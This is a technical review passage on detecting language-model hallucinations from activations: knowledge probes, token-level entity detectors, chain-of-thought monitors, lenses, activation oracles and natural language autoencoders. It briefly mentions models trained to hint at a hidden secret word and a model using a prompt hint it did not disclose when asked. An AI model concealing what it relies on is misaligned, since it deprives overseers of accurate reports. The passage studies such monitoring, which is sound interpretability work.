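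Familiarity with a subject doesn't rule out a false stored fact, either. An undated forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, reports that Gemma 2 2B, in Arabic, confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that steering with entity features still works in this case. This is one informal example, but it fits the idea that such features depend on whether the model has something to recall, true or false. Cheang and colleagues treat wrong answers that come from a strong association with the subject as a separate class of hallucination.

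### Estimating knowledge from the subject alone

An earlier method gives a graded estimate of how much a model knows about a subject. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained a probe called KEEN using only the model's activations for the subject's name. They prompted the model with "This document describes" followed by the name, then averaged the activations at the name's last token over three neighbouring layers about three quarters of the way through the network.

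KEEN's training label for each subject is the share of questions about it that the model answered correctly. The researchers asked about five questions per subject, so three correct answers out of five about Napoleon would give a label of 0.6. On subjects outside the training set, the probe's estimate had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's actual accuracy, depending on the model. Squaring these correlations shows that the estimate accounted for between a third and just under half of the variation in accuracy between subjects.

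The KEEN probe may instead be detecting how famous the subject is. Views of the subject's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32, but this comparison favors the probe because page views are very unevenly distributed and the correlation coefficient measures only linear relationships. When Gottesman and Geva used a capped logarithm of page views instead, popularity almost matched the probe (0.65 versus 0.66) on a related task, predicting the share of correct claims in a biography, for Vicuna 13B. KEEN had a clearer lead in the other comparisons.

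Gottesman and Geva also trained LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about a subject, repeating this separately for 20 subjects. Accuracy on questions about those subjects rose by 0.16 on average, and their KEEN scores, from a probe trained before the extra training, rose by 0.18. The subjects' popularity on Wikipedia stayed the same, so it cannot explain the increase. Greater familiarity with their names still could, since the extra training supplied the names along with the facts.

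In the same experiment, the extra training made the model worse at questions about other subjects, but their KEEN scores hardly moved. For 85 of these subjects, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24. When the researchers copied the subject's activations from an intermediate layer to a point near the end of the network, bypassing the layers between, accuracy returned to roughly its old level. The facts were still in the model's activations, but its later layers were suppressing them. KEEN therefore measures something closer to whether facts are stored than to whether the model can recall them, and a monitor based on it would have missed these failures.

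KEEN also cannot distinguish between facts about the same subject. In Gottesman and Geva's example, KEEN predicts that a model will be 55% accurate about Napoleon, but that score doesn't show whether the model can name the military academy he attended.

### Predicting success from the whole question

A probe at the end of the question can use information about the fact requested as well as the subject. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested a very simple version on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and for those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The score for a new question is

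$$s(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\text{true}} + \mu_{\text{false}})$$

The score is positive if the activation is closer to the average for correct answers and negative if it is closer to the average for wrong ones. As few as 160 training questions gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of nearly 50,000. The signal was weak in early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network.

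The researchers trained the probe on TriviaQA, a large set of general trivia questions, and compared it with two methods that don't read activations. In the first, they asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage. In the second, they trained a classifier on question embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. This classifier could learn which questions tend to be hard, but it had no access to the answering model's internal state.

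The embedding classifier was slightly better than the probe on additional trivia questions, but the probe did better when the topic changed. Its AUC was higher than the best alternative's by 0.05 to 0.18 on which country a city is in, 0.10 to 0.22 on people's birth years, and 0.04 to 0.15 on Olympic gold medallists. None of the methods worked well on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Models that replied "I don't know" without being told to tended to do so on questions with low scores.

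Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, try to make the activations easier to read by inserting a few extra vectors among the token embeddings at the model's input, most often at the beginning. These vectors don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts them together with the weights of a linear probe, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Five inserted vectors of 4,096 numbers each, plus a probe of the same width and its bias, have 24,577 trainable numbers in total.

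The labels are the usual ones for a correctness probe. On TriviaQA, an answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. The researchers also used GSM8K and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. The probe reads activations either at the end of the question (the before-generation setting) or near the end of the finished answer, after the model has processed it (the after-answer setting). The AUC scores below come from the after-answer setting.

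| Dataset and detector | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, linear probe | 0.766 | 0.762 | 0.755 |
| TriviaQA, PEP | 0.793 | 0.856 | 0.868 |
| GSM8K, linear probe | 0.821 | 0.776 | 0.704 |
| GSM8K, PEP | 0.879 | 0.839 | 0.783 |
| MedQA, linear probe | 0.514 | 0.700 | 0.737 |
| MedQA, PEP | 0.519 | 0.734 | 0.838 |

In eight of the nine combinations, PEP applied to the question alone also beat the linear probe applied to the finished answer. A substantial part of the error signal is therefore available before the model writes anything. The answer may still add information, because the two detectors differ in method as well as input.

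The inserted vectors change the activations of every token after them. To leave the answer unaffected, a monitor would have to process the question once with the vectors and once without. Its score would then come from the run with the vectors, so it would be only indirect evidence about the recall that produces the answer.

PEP also transfers poorly to new kinds of questions. Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two of the three datasets and tested them on the third. PEP scored 0.625 on TriviaQA but little better than guessing on MedQA (0.527) and GSM8K (0.516). The linear probe scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe transferred better, but mostly from one set of short factual questions to another.

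### Knowledge, popularity or difficulty

A question-only probe could forecast errors well just by recognising hard questions, as the embedding classifier's success on TriviaQA shows. The probe's advantage on new topics suggests that activations contain something more general, but Ashuach and colleagues' comparison between models showed that little of it need be specific to the answering model.

Mrykhin and Malykh's results also support this. They used detectors built on one model to judge TriviaQA answers from another. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, but the best detector for any given set of answers was usually the one built on the largest model, Qwen3 32B. The larger model may have stored more of the facts needed to recognise a wrong answer.

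Some of what a probe picks up may be more superficial than difficulty, such as the length of the prompt. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last prompt token predicted whether the model's code would pass its tests with an AUC of 0.881, but prompt length alone gave 0.657. The study also included a version that removed from the activations whatever length could predict linearly. This addresses one shallow cue, but not difficulty that is unrelated to length.

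*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) compares probes that predict how hard people find a problem with probes that predict whether the model will solve it. For human difficulty, a linear probe did about as well as a small neural network. For predicting whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, would succeed at its high reasoning setting, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.64 and the network had 0.76. The activations therefore seem to encode the two properties differently. The result also suggests that linear probes may work less well on models that reason at length before answering.

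The cleanest way to rule out both popularity and difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. This is impossible before generation, because runs on the same prompt have the same activations until the model samples different tokens.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. A probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, in examples where the model had not yet stated an answer. It predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. The test set included only 45 wrong answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the visible text did about as well across questions. However, some signal remained between two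 answers to the same question, which neither the subject's fame nor the question's difficulty can explain.

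## Scoring each token while the answer is generated

Once the model starts writing, a monitor can judge the answer itself as well as how likely the model is to get the question right. In a long answer, the monitor also has to identify which claims are wrong, because one sentence of a biography may give the right birthplace and an invented employer. Fact-checking systems such as SAFE and FActScore do this by splitting the finished text into claims and looking up each one. A single sentence can contain tens of claims, and each may need several searches, so these systems are too slow and expensive to run while the model writes.

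Obeso, Arditi and colleagues describe a detector that needs much less compute in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. It scores entities, such as names, dates and citations, instead of whole claims. An entity occupies a specific run of tokens, so the detector can score it as soon as the model has generated it.

### Labels from a model with web search

To train the detector, the researchers needed long answers with the errors marked. They took the 2,280 prompts in an existing set, LongFact, and added about ten times as many of their own on specialised topics, notable people, research literature and landmark court cases. They kept to well-known cases because the models often declined to discuss obscure ones. Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible.

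Claude 4 Sonnet then extracted the entities from each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two labels count as hallucinated. To be supported, an entity had to be real and correct in its context. Claude sometimes commented on text that was not in the answer, so the researchers discarded any extract that did not match the answer word for word.

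To check the labels, the researchers had a human annotator independently label a sample of 50 entities using web search. The annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The researchers also had a model paraphrase Wikipedia passages and plant 904 errors in them. Claude found 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities. All the errors it missed were ones it had not extracted for checking.

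These error rates matter because the same process labelled the test data. If 200 of 1,000 entities were wrong, Claude would flag about 161 of them and about 126 of the 800 correct ones, so 44% of the entities labelled as hallucinated would be correct. Real answers may have a different share of errors, and they are probably harder to check than paraphrased Wikipedia.

The labelling mistakes are also unlikely to be random. True but obscure details are hard to confirm by searching, and the labelling rule counts unconfirmed details as hallucinated. Models also tend to recall obscure details poorly. Training and testing therefore both reward a probe to some extent for detecting obscurity.

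### From token scores to entity scores

The detector is a linear probe on the residual stream, about 95% of the way through the network (layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B). It gives each token $i$ a probability $p_i$ of belonging to a hallucinated entity, and an entity's score is the highest $p_i$ among its tokens.

Training has to deal with labels that cover more text than the actual error. In the phrase "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, but the label applies to the whole phrase. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two penalties:

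$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega\sum_{s}\ell\Big(y_s,\ \max_{i \in s} p_i\Big)$$

Here $y_s$ is 1 if the labelled phrase, or span, $s$ is hallucinated and 0 if it is supported. Each token in a span takes the span's label, and tokens outside any span have $y_i = 0$. The penalty $\ell$ is the usual one for training a probe. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside a span and 1 for all others, because ordinary tokens greatly outnumber entity tokens.

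Suppose the probe scores the four tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the year is wrong. Before weighting, the token-by-token penalties add up to 6.3, almost all from the low scores on the three tokens that contain no error. The second term uses only the highest score, 0.9, and its penalty is 0.1. If the year were right, the second term would be 2.3 for the same scores, and the probe could reduce it only by lowering its highest score.

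The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learns from every token at first, which makes training stable, and can later learn mainly from the token that reveals the error.

A stronger version also adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable matrices, to the model's layers below the probe and trains them along with it. The adapters make errors easier to detect, but they can also change what the model writes. With the setting used for most experiments, a judge model preferred the adapted Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the original's only 34% of the time. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities raised this to 53% and lowered the AUC only from 0.894 to 0.890, still well above the linear probe's 0.854.

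### Results on long answers

The main point of comparison is semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning when one samples it repeatedly. To score an entity, the researchers took the answer up to that point and had the model continue it ten times. GPT-4.1 then grouped continuations that implied each other. If a fraction $p(c)$ of the continuations falls into group $c$, the semantic entropy is

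$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

If five of ten continuations give a birth year of 1998, three give 2002 and two give 2001, $H$ is about 1.03. If all ten give the same year, $H$ is 0, even if that year is wrong. In long text, $H$ can also be high for harmless reasons, since a sentence about someone's career might continue with any of several true facts.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each cell shows the AUC, followed by the share of errors caught at a 10% false positive rate.

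| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.72 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 / 0.26 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.91 / 0.71 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| MATH (mathematical solutions) | 0.79 / 0.40 | 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.65 |

On long answers, the linear probe is clearly better than semantic entropy and needs no extra samples. It was not trained on HealthBench's medical prompts, but it does as well on them as on LongFact. At a false positive rate of 10%, it misses about a third of the errors. If an answer contained 50 entities, ten of them wrong, the probe would flag six or seven of the wrong ones and four of the 40 correct ones. Obeso and colleagues used a detector of this kind to halt doubtful answers, but they consider it too unreliable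 for practical deployment.

The advantage is smaller on short answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the ordinary entropy of the next-token probabilities had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe. The TriviaQA test is easier than real use because it includes only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

Asking the model directly worked much less well on long text. When the researchers quoted a sentence from the model's answer and asked whether it contained a hallucination, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models for this task barely helped. The activations therefore contained information about errors that neither prompting nor this training got the models to state.

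The result on MATH is surprising because the detector was trained on labelled entities, which mathematical solutions lack. The detector may have learned something general about correctness. Solution length could also explain part of the result, since each solution gets the score of its highest-scoring token. A longer solution has more chances to include a high-scoring token, and models often write more on problems they get wrong.

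Probes trained only on short answers from TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower on the long answers in LongFact than probes trained on long answers, however much short-answer data the researchers added. When tested on short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below probes trained on short ones. This is inconvenient because short answers are easy to label, while long ones require a search for every entity. The gap on long answers also limits what we can conclude about them from the many probe studies that use only trivia questions.

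A more flexible probe may improve detection without changing the model. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) compared linear probes with small neural networks on Qwen2.5-7B, using token labels from the same kind of long answers. The neural network did better in three of four comparisons, raising the AUC from 0.902 to 0.953 in one of them, but the linear probe was slightly better in the fourth.

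### Detecting errors in another model's text

Obeso and colleagues found that the detectors worked almost as well when one model wrote the answer and the detectors used a different model's activations. Those activations contain no record of how the writer recalled anything, which suggests that the detectors do not depend on traces of failed recall in the model that wrote the answer.

They trained a detector on each of five models, using that model's own answers, and then ran each model and its detector on the other models' answers. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of what the detector achieved on its own model's text. The source of the training text also made little difference. A detector built on Mistral Small 24B performed about the same whether it was trained on Mistral's answers or on those of Llama 3.1 8B. The two Llama detectors behind the main results were trained on answers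 from all five models.

Much of the signal must therefore come from reading the text. As a model processes the words "born in 2002" after someone's name, it computes what it would expect there, whoever wrote them. A probe can learn to detect when the text conflicts with that expectation, or when the model has little stored information about the subject. This still involves recall, but the recall happens as the model reads. When a model monitors its own output, it both writes and reads the text, so a good score doesn't show which of the two the signal comes from.

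The differences between models support this explanation. Detectors built on larger models did better on every model's text, as one would expect if they relied heavily on the reader's stored facts. Larger models also have more adapter parameters, which may account for some of their lead. All the detectors did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may write true things that a smaller reader lacks the knowledge to confirm, so the reader rates them as suspect. Mrykhin and Malykh similarly found that the best detector for any model's trivia answers was usually the one built on the largest model.

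Probes on a small model that reads a text can find the exact token at which a hallucination begins better than probes on the larger model that wrote it. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) had SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, read text by Mistral 7B, and compared probes on the two models' activations at this task. Such tokens are very rare, so they used the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages the share of flagged tokens that are real errors as the threshold varies. Guessing would score 0.005. The best probe on SmolLM2 scored 0.242, and the best on Mistral's own activations scored 0.221.

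That difference is too small to show that using an outside model is better. The test set contained only 57 tokens where a hallucination began, and the researchers trained each probe only once. Mistral's own activations worked better with the two simplest types of probe. The experiment still shows that a detector can get much of the available signal without access to the model that generated the text, even if the detector uses a less capable model.

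*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) scores each word without using the activations of the model that wrote it. Its 33 features include whether the word occurs in the source document, whether the document supports the sentence, and how unexpected the word is to a small language model. A recurrent network, which processes the features in order, had an AUC of 0.840. The AUC fell by less than 4% when the test text came from a model whose answers the network was not trained on.

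In Itkin's study, the detector could compare the answer with a supplied document to find unsupported statements. A monitor of recall has no such source. The study still helps interpret token scores because it shows how strongly errors cluster. A word that followed a hallucinated word was also hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a word that followed one that wasn't. A detector can therefore score well across all tokens by recognising errors already under way. Predicting where an error starts is much harder, as Gupta and Buscaldi's low scores show.

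It may not matter to a user whether the signal comes from the model that wrote the text or from a model that reads it. An open model can monitor a closed one this way, although it has to process the text a second time. But the cross-model results weaken the claim that such a monitor measures how well the writing model is recalling facts as it generates the text. At most, the signal specific to the writing model is the small advantage that remains when a model scores its own text.

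### False relations between real entities

Entity scores are less suited to errors in which every name is real. One phrase that Claude extracted from Llama 3.1 8B's test answers is "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The Senate and the senator both exist, so any error is in how the statement connects them rather than in any single token. The sentence may become false only at an ordinary word such as "opposition".

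False connections between real names are harder to detect, both in the labels and in the activations. Claude was told to extract the shortest possible piece of text, which suits an invented name but not a false connection. When it could not attribute the error to one entity, it sometimes labelled a whole clause. Half of the labelled spans were no longer than five tokens, but a tenth were longer than about 13. In the activations, each real name may register as familiar, as "Andrej Karpathy" did for Claude when it credited him with someone else's paper. The probe therefore needs a signal about whether the model associates the two names in the way the sentence states, and a false association could be as strong as a true one.

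Obeso and colleagues found that their probes did about equally well on dates, people, organisations and other types of entity. This breakdown doesn't separate cases where the model invents a person from cases where it states a false relation about a real one, so the probes may be weak on one kind of error even if the overall AUC is high.

A detector that scores claims suits these errors better, because a claim includes the relation. Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, trained lightweight probes on the activations from a single long answer. Gupta and Buscaldi describe the method as giving each claim one score. But the system must wait until the model has finished a claim and then identify where the claim begins and ends.

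Han and colleagues tested models of up to 405 billion parameters and found that their probes performed about as well as methods that sample many answers, with up to 100 times less computation. Obeso and colleagues, by contrast, found that their probes performed much better than semantic entropy. The two studies differ in what they score and in how they apply the sampling methods, so the figures don't show which probe is better. Both studies found that probes can transfer between models. Han and colleagues' probes also worked when smaller open models read text that another model had written.

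### Errors along a chain of reasoning

Models that reason before answering may write dozens of sentences that the user never reads. An early mistake can make everything after it useless, even if each later sentence follows correctly from the one before. For example, if a model places a city in the wrong country and then correctly names that country's capital, the second statement adds no new error but doesn't help answer the question.

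*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each sentence, or "step", two labels. The step label records whether the sentence introduces something false or unsupported. The prefix label records whether the reasoning up to that point has gone wrong and not recovered. Claude 4.5 assigned both labels to about 202,000 steps from three models, and people checked a sample.

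| Share labelled as hallucinated | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual steps | 38.8% | 36.0% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning up to each step | 59.0% | 50.7% | 27.6% |
| Final answers | 73.5% | 66.6% | 48.3% |

The step probe needs one vector for a sentence of $L$ tokens. Averaging over all the reasoning so far would make each new sentence count for less and less, so the researchers average only within the current sentence and give later tokens more weight:

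$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{L} e^{u_k}}\, h_j, \qquad u_j = \frac{j-1}{L-1}$$

The vector $z$ combines the activation vector $h_j$ from every token $j$. The last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first, since $u_j$ runs from 0 at the first token to 1 at the last. The step probe receives $z$ after it is scaled to a standard length. A second probe predicts the prefix label from the same scaled vector, with the step probe's score as a guide.

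The step probe's AUC was 0.878 for Llama, 0.867 for Qwen and 0.933 for the DeepSeek model. A plain average over the whole chain scored 0.823, 0.810 and 0.904. The paper's introduction claims over 87% accuracy for both kinds of label, but its step-level accuracies are 80%, 79% and 93%, so the claim fits the AUC better.

The probe caught the smallest share of errors early in the chain, where a warning would prevent the most wasted reasoning. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught only about a third of the faulty steps in the first third of Llama's chains, but over 80% in the last third. Its AUC fell from about 0.89 to 0.82, however, so it was worse at distinguishing faulty steps from sound ones late in the chain. It caught more late errors largely because it gave late steps higher scores in general, and errors were also more common there.

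Lu and colleagues also state that the method correctly identifies 78% of chains as the reasoning unfolds. Assuming that every Llama chain ends in a hallucinated answer would be right 73% of the time. When Claude annotated the chains to produce the labels, it also took into account whether the final answer was correct, which is information a live monitor would not have.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, follow a probe's output through the whole chain of thought. They tested whether this output could predict harmful final responses and wrong answers to math problems in seven reasoning models. They did not test factual hallucination.

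A probe that read only the latest token was too unstable to follow, with its score changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. The researchers instead kept the highest value so far in each dimension of the probe's internal vector:

$$\bar{z}_t = \max_{1 \le i \le t} z_i$$

The probe's final layer converts this running maximum into a score, which can still fall. On one standard test of harmful responses, taking the maximum over the tokens raised the average AUC from 0.72 to 0.925. A second classifier then used features of how the score changed over time, such as its trend and how often it crossed its average.

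Errors in mathematics were much harder to predict. Without the path features, the AUC was 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. Some of the poor results on GSM8K came from grading that rejected answers in the wrong format. The path features raised the AUC by 0.063 on average when the researchers held out one category of MATH problems at a time. For the five Qwen and Llama models, these features did not help when the classifier was trained on one of the two datasets and tested on the other.

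After only 5% of the reasoning, the classifier's predictions of math errors were already close to their best. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take this to mean that faulty reasoning becomes unstable almost at once. But the classifier also had the probe's scores on the problem itself, so it may have been recognising hard problems, as the probes that read only the question seem to do. If it had been detecting mistakes as the model made them, its predictions should have improved more as the reasoning went on.

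## Decoding the content of a belief from activations

A user can learn from a warning score that an answer is doubtful, but not what the model has stored instead. A monitor that could decode the stored answer could compare it with the answer in the text and show the user both.

### Comparing the stored answer with the stated one

Take an invented composer, Ilse Marrow. Suppose a model has stored that she was born in Trieste, but in a short biography it writes "Marrow was born in Vienna". A compare-and-flag monitor would handle the sentence in four steps:

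1. Find the claim and split it into a subject (Ilse Marrow), a relation (place of birth) and a value (Vienna).
2. Take the activations at the last token of her name and at the word "in", just before the model generates "Vienna".
3. Decode the birthplace that the model has stored, which is Trieste.
4. Compare the two values and flag the sentence because they differ.

If the monitor took its activations after "Vienna", it might just decode the answer the model had just written. The comparison also has to check whether answers agree in meaning, since their wording can differ. "Trieste" agrees with "a port in north-eastern Italy", and if Marrow was born in 1890, "Austria-Hungary" agrees with both Trieste and Vienna.

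This check compares the answer with the fact the model has stored, which may itself be wrong. If the model had stored Vienna by mistake, the decoder would return Vienna and the monitor would raise no alarm. The monitor can catch only errors in which the model has the right value but outputs another, as with the suppressed answers that Jiang and colleagues found in the middle layers. It also raises a false alarm whenever the answer is correct but the decoder returns the wrong city, so its reliability depends almost entirely on step 3.

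### Lenses that read single words

The simplest decoders turn an activation into a ranking of words. For a vector $h$ from a middle layer, the logit lens gives

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h)\big)$$

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and "norm" rescales the vector as the model does before its own output. The method assumes that a middle layer encodes words the same way the last layer does. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, relaxes this assumption by replacing $h$ with $A_\ell h + b_\ell$, where the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ are trained for each layer $\ell$ to make the reading match the model's final output probabilities. The readings become clearer, but this training target doesn't suit the monitor well, because the lens learns to predict what the model is about to output, and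 the monitor is meant to detect a stored answer that the model isn't about to output.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference between layers in another way. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one, $t'$. They average this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

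$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

The result is a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to output now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In another example, the list included a protein's biological function when the prompt gave only the raw sequence. That is close to reading a recalled fact, but one example doesn't show how often this works. The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network and become predictions of the next token in the last few layers.

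The averaging also affects which words the lens can find. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) shows that the lens favors directions whose effects grow in a similar way across positions. A fact that affects the output only in a few unusual contexts might therefore rank low even if the activation contains it.

All three lenses return words without the relations between them. At the word "in", a lens might rank "Trieste", "Vienna", "Italian" and "opera" highly, but this would not show whether the model believes Marrow was born in Trieste and studied in Vienna or the reverse. Propositional probes recover such relations, but from statements in the prompt. The basic Jacobian lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which excludes many names.

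### Letting a second run describe the activation

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the model itself to translate an activation into text. The experimenter runs the model on "Marrow was born in" and copies the activation vector at the last token. The experimenter then runs the model on a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is" with a placeholder token, replaces the placeholder's activation with the copied vector, and lets the model continue. If the vector encodes Trieste in a usable form, the model may output "Trieste". The method needs no training when both runs use the same model.

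The usual way of scoring Patchscopes overstates its usefulness to a monitor. As Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, experimenters insert the vector at every layer of the second run, one layer at a time, and count the reading as correct if the answer appears in any of the outputs. A monitor doesn't know the right answer, so with a 32-layer model it would have 32 candidate readings and no way to choose between them. Li and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Accuracy was 21% to 73% with the usual scoring, but 4% to 22% when they inserted the vector at a single layer.

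### Models trained to answer questions about activations

A language model can also learn to read activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four models to answer questions about the original models' activations. The question goes in as ordinary text, along with one placeholder token for each activation vector. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each vector $v$ to the activation $h$ at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

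$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The monitor would insert the activations for Marrow's name with the question "Where was this person born?" The oracle is trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a hidden system prompt, yes/no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues' PersonaQA experiment comes close to the test a compare-and-flag monitor would need. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with a country and five favorites, such as a food and a board game. They ran each model on only "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle what her favorite food was. The oracle was built from the model before this fine-tuning, so it had not been trained on the biographies. On the open models, it was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for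 an untrained copy. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time.

The fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. Asking the model therefore recovered most of the facts, but using an oracle to read the activations for the name did not. Those activations may have encoded the facts poorly, since the same models did little better than chance when the researchers turned the questions into yes/no form.

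A compare-and-flag monitor built on these oracles would be unusable. If it decoded the stored value 35% of the time and a wrong one otherwise, it would flag 65% of the answers that matched what the model had stored. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles aren't trained to express uncertainty, so they often answer even when they have little information. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) found that the answers were often too vague to check, and that oracles confidently made things up when pushed to be specific.

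Sampling several answers from an activation oracle helps to separate readings from guesses. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tested this on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. A single answer from the oracle named the word 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least eight of ten answers to agree left 19.4% of the cases, and the agreed answer was correct in 94.3% of those.

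Suppose the filter worked equally well on 1,000 factual claims, of which 100 contradicted what the model had stored. It would return readings for 194 claims, including about 19 of the contradictions, and about 18 of those 19 readings would be correct. Wrong readings would cause about ten false alarms, and the monitor would miss the 81 contradictions that had no reading. Ordinary facts would probably be harder to decode, because the fine-tuning made the secret word relevant to every conversation.

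Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, make it easier to check what an answer rests on. Their encoder converts each activation vector $a$ from Llama 3.1 8B into a short list of concepts and passes only those to the model that answers the question:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

TopK keeps the 16 largest of 32,768 concept scores and sets the rest to zero. The encoder never receives the question, so its list of concepts can't be tailored to a particular answer. Each concept has an automatically written description, and a user can look for concepts that support the decoder's claim. For example, Llama often states that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. Date-related concepts were among the most active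 in over 90% of cases, and earlier work had traced the error to neurons that respond to dates.

Huang and colleagues mainly test the decoder on assumptions about the user, attempts to trick the model into harmful answers, hints in the prompt and artificially inserted concepts. In the hint test, the prompt included the answer to a hard question about prime numbers, and the decoder's output revealed the model's use of that answer much more often than the model's own replies did when it was asked. This design may be poorly suited to stored facts, because the decoder can name Trieste only if 16 concepts per token are enough to distinguish it from other cities, and many of the concepts are much broader than a single city.

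### Natural language autoencoders

A model that answers questions about activations can pick up an answer from the question. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this because they describe an activation without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

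An NLA consists of two language models, both initialised from the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ receives a single activation vector $h$ in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short passages of text, $z$. The reconstructor $R$ receives only this text and tries to reproduce the vector. Training reduces the average reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

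The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from text to vector, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to a better reconstruction more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

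Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error were 0.24, the FVE would be 0.7.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the source text, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They also penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point. After reinforcement learning, the FVE reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

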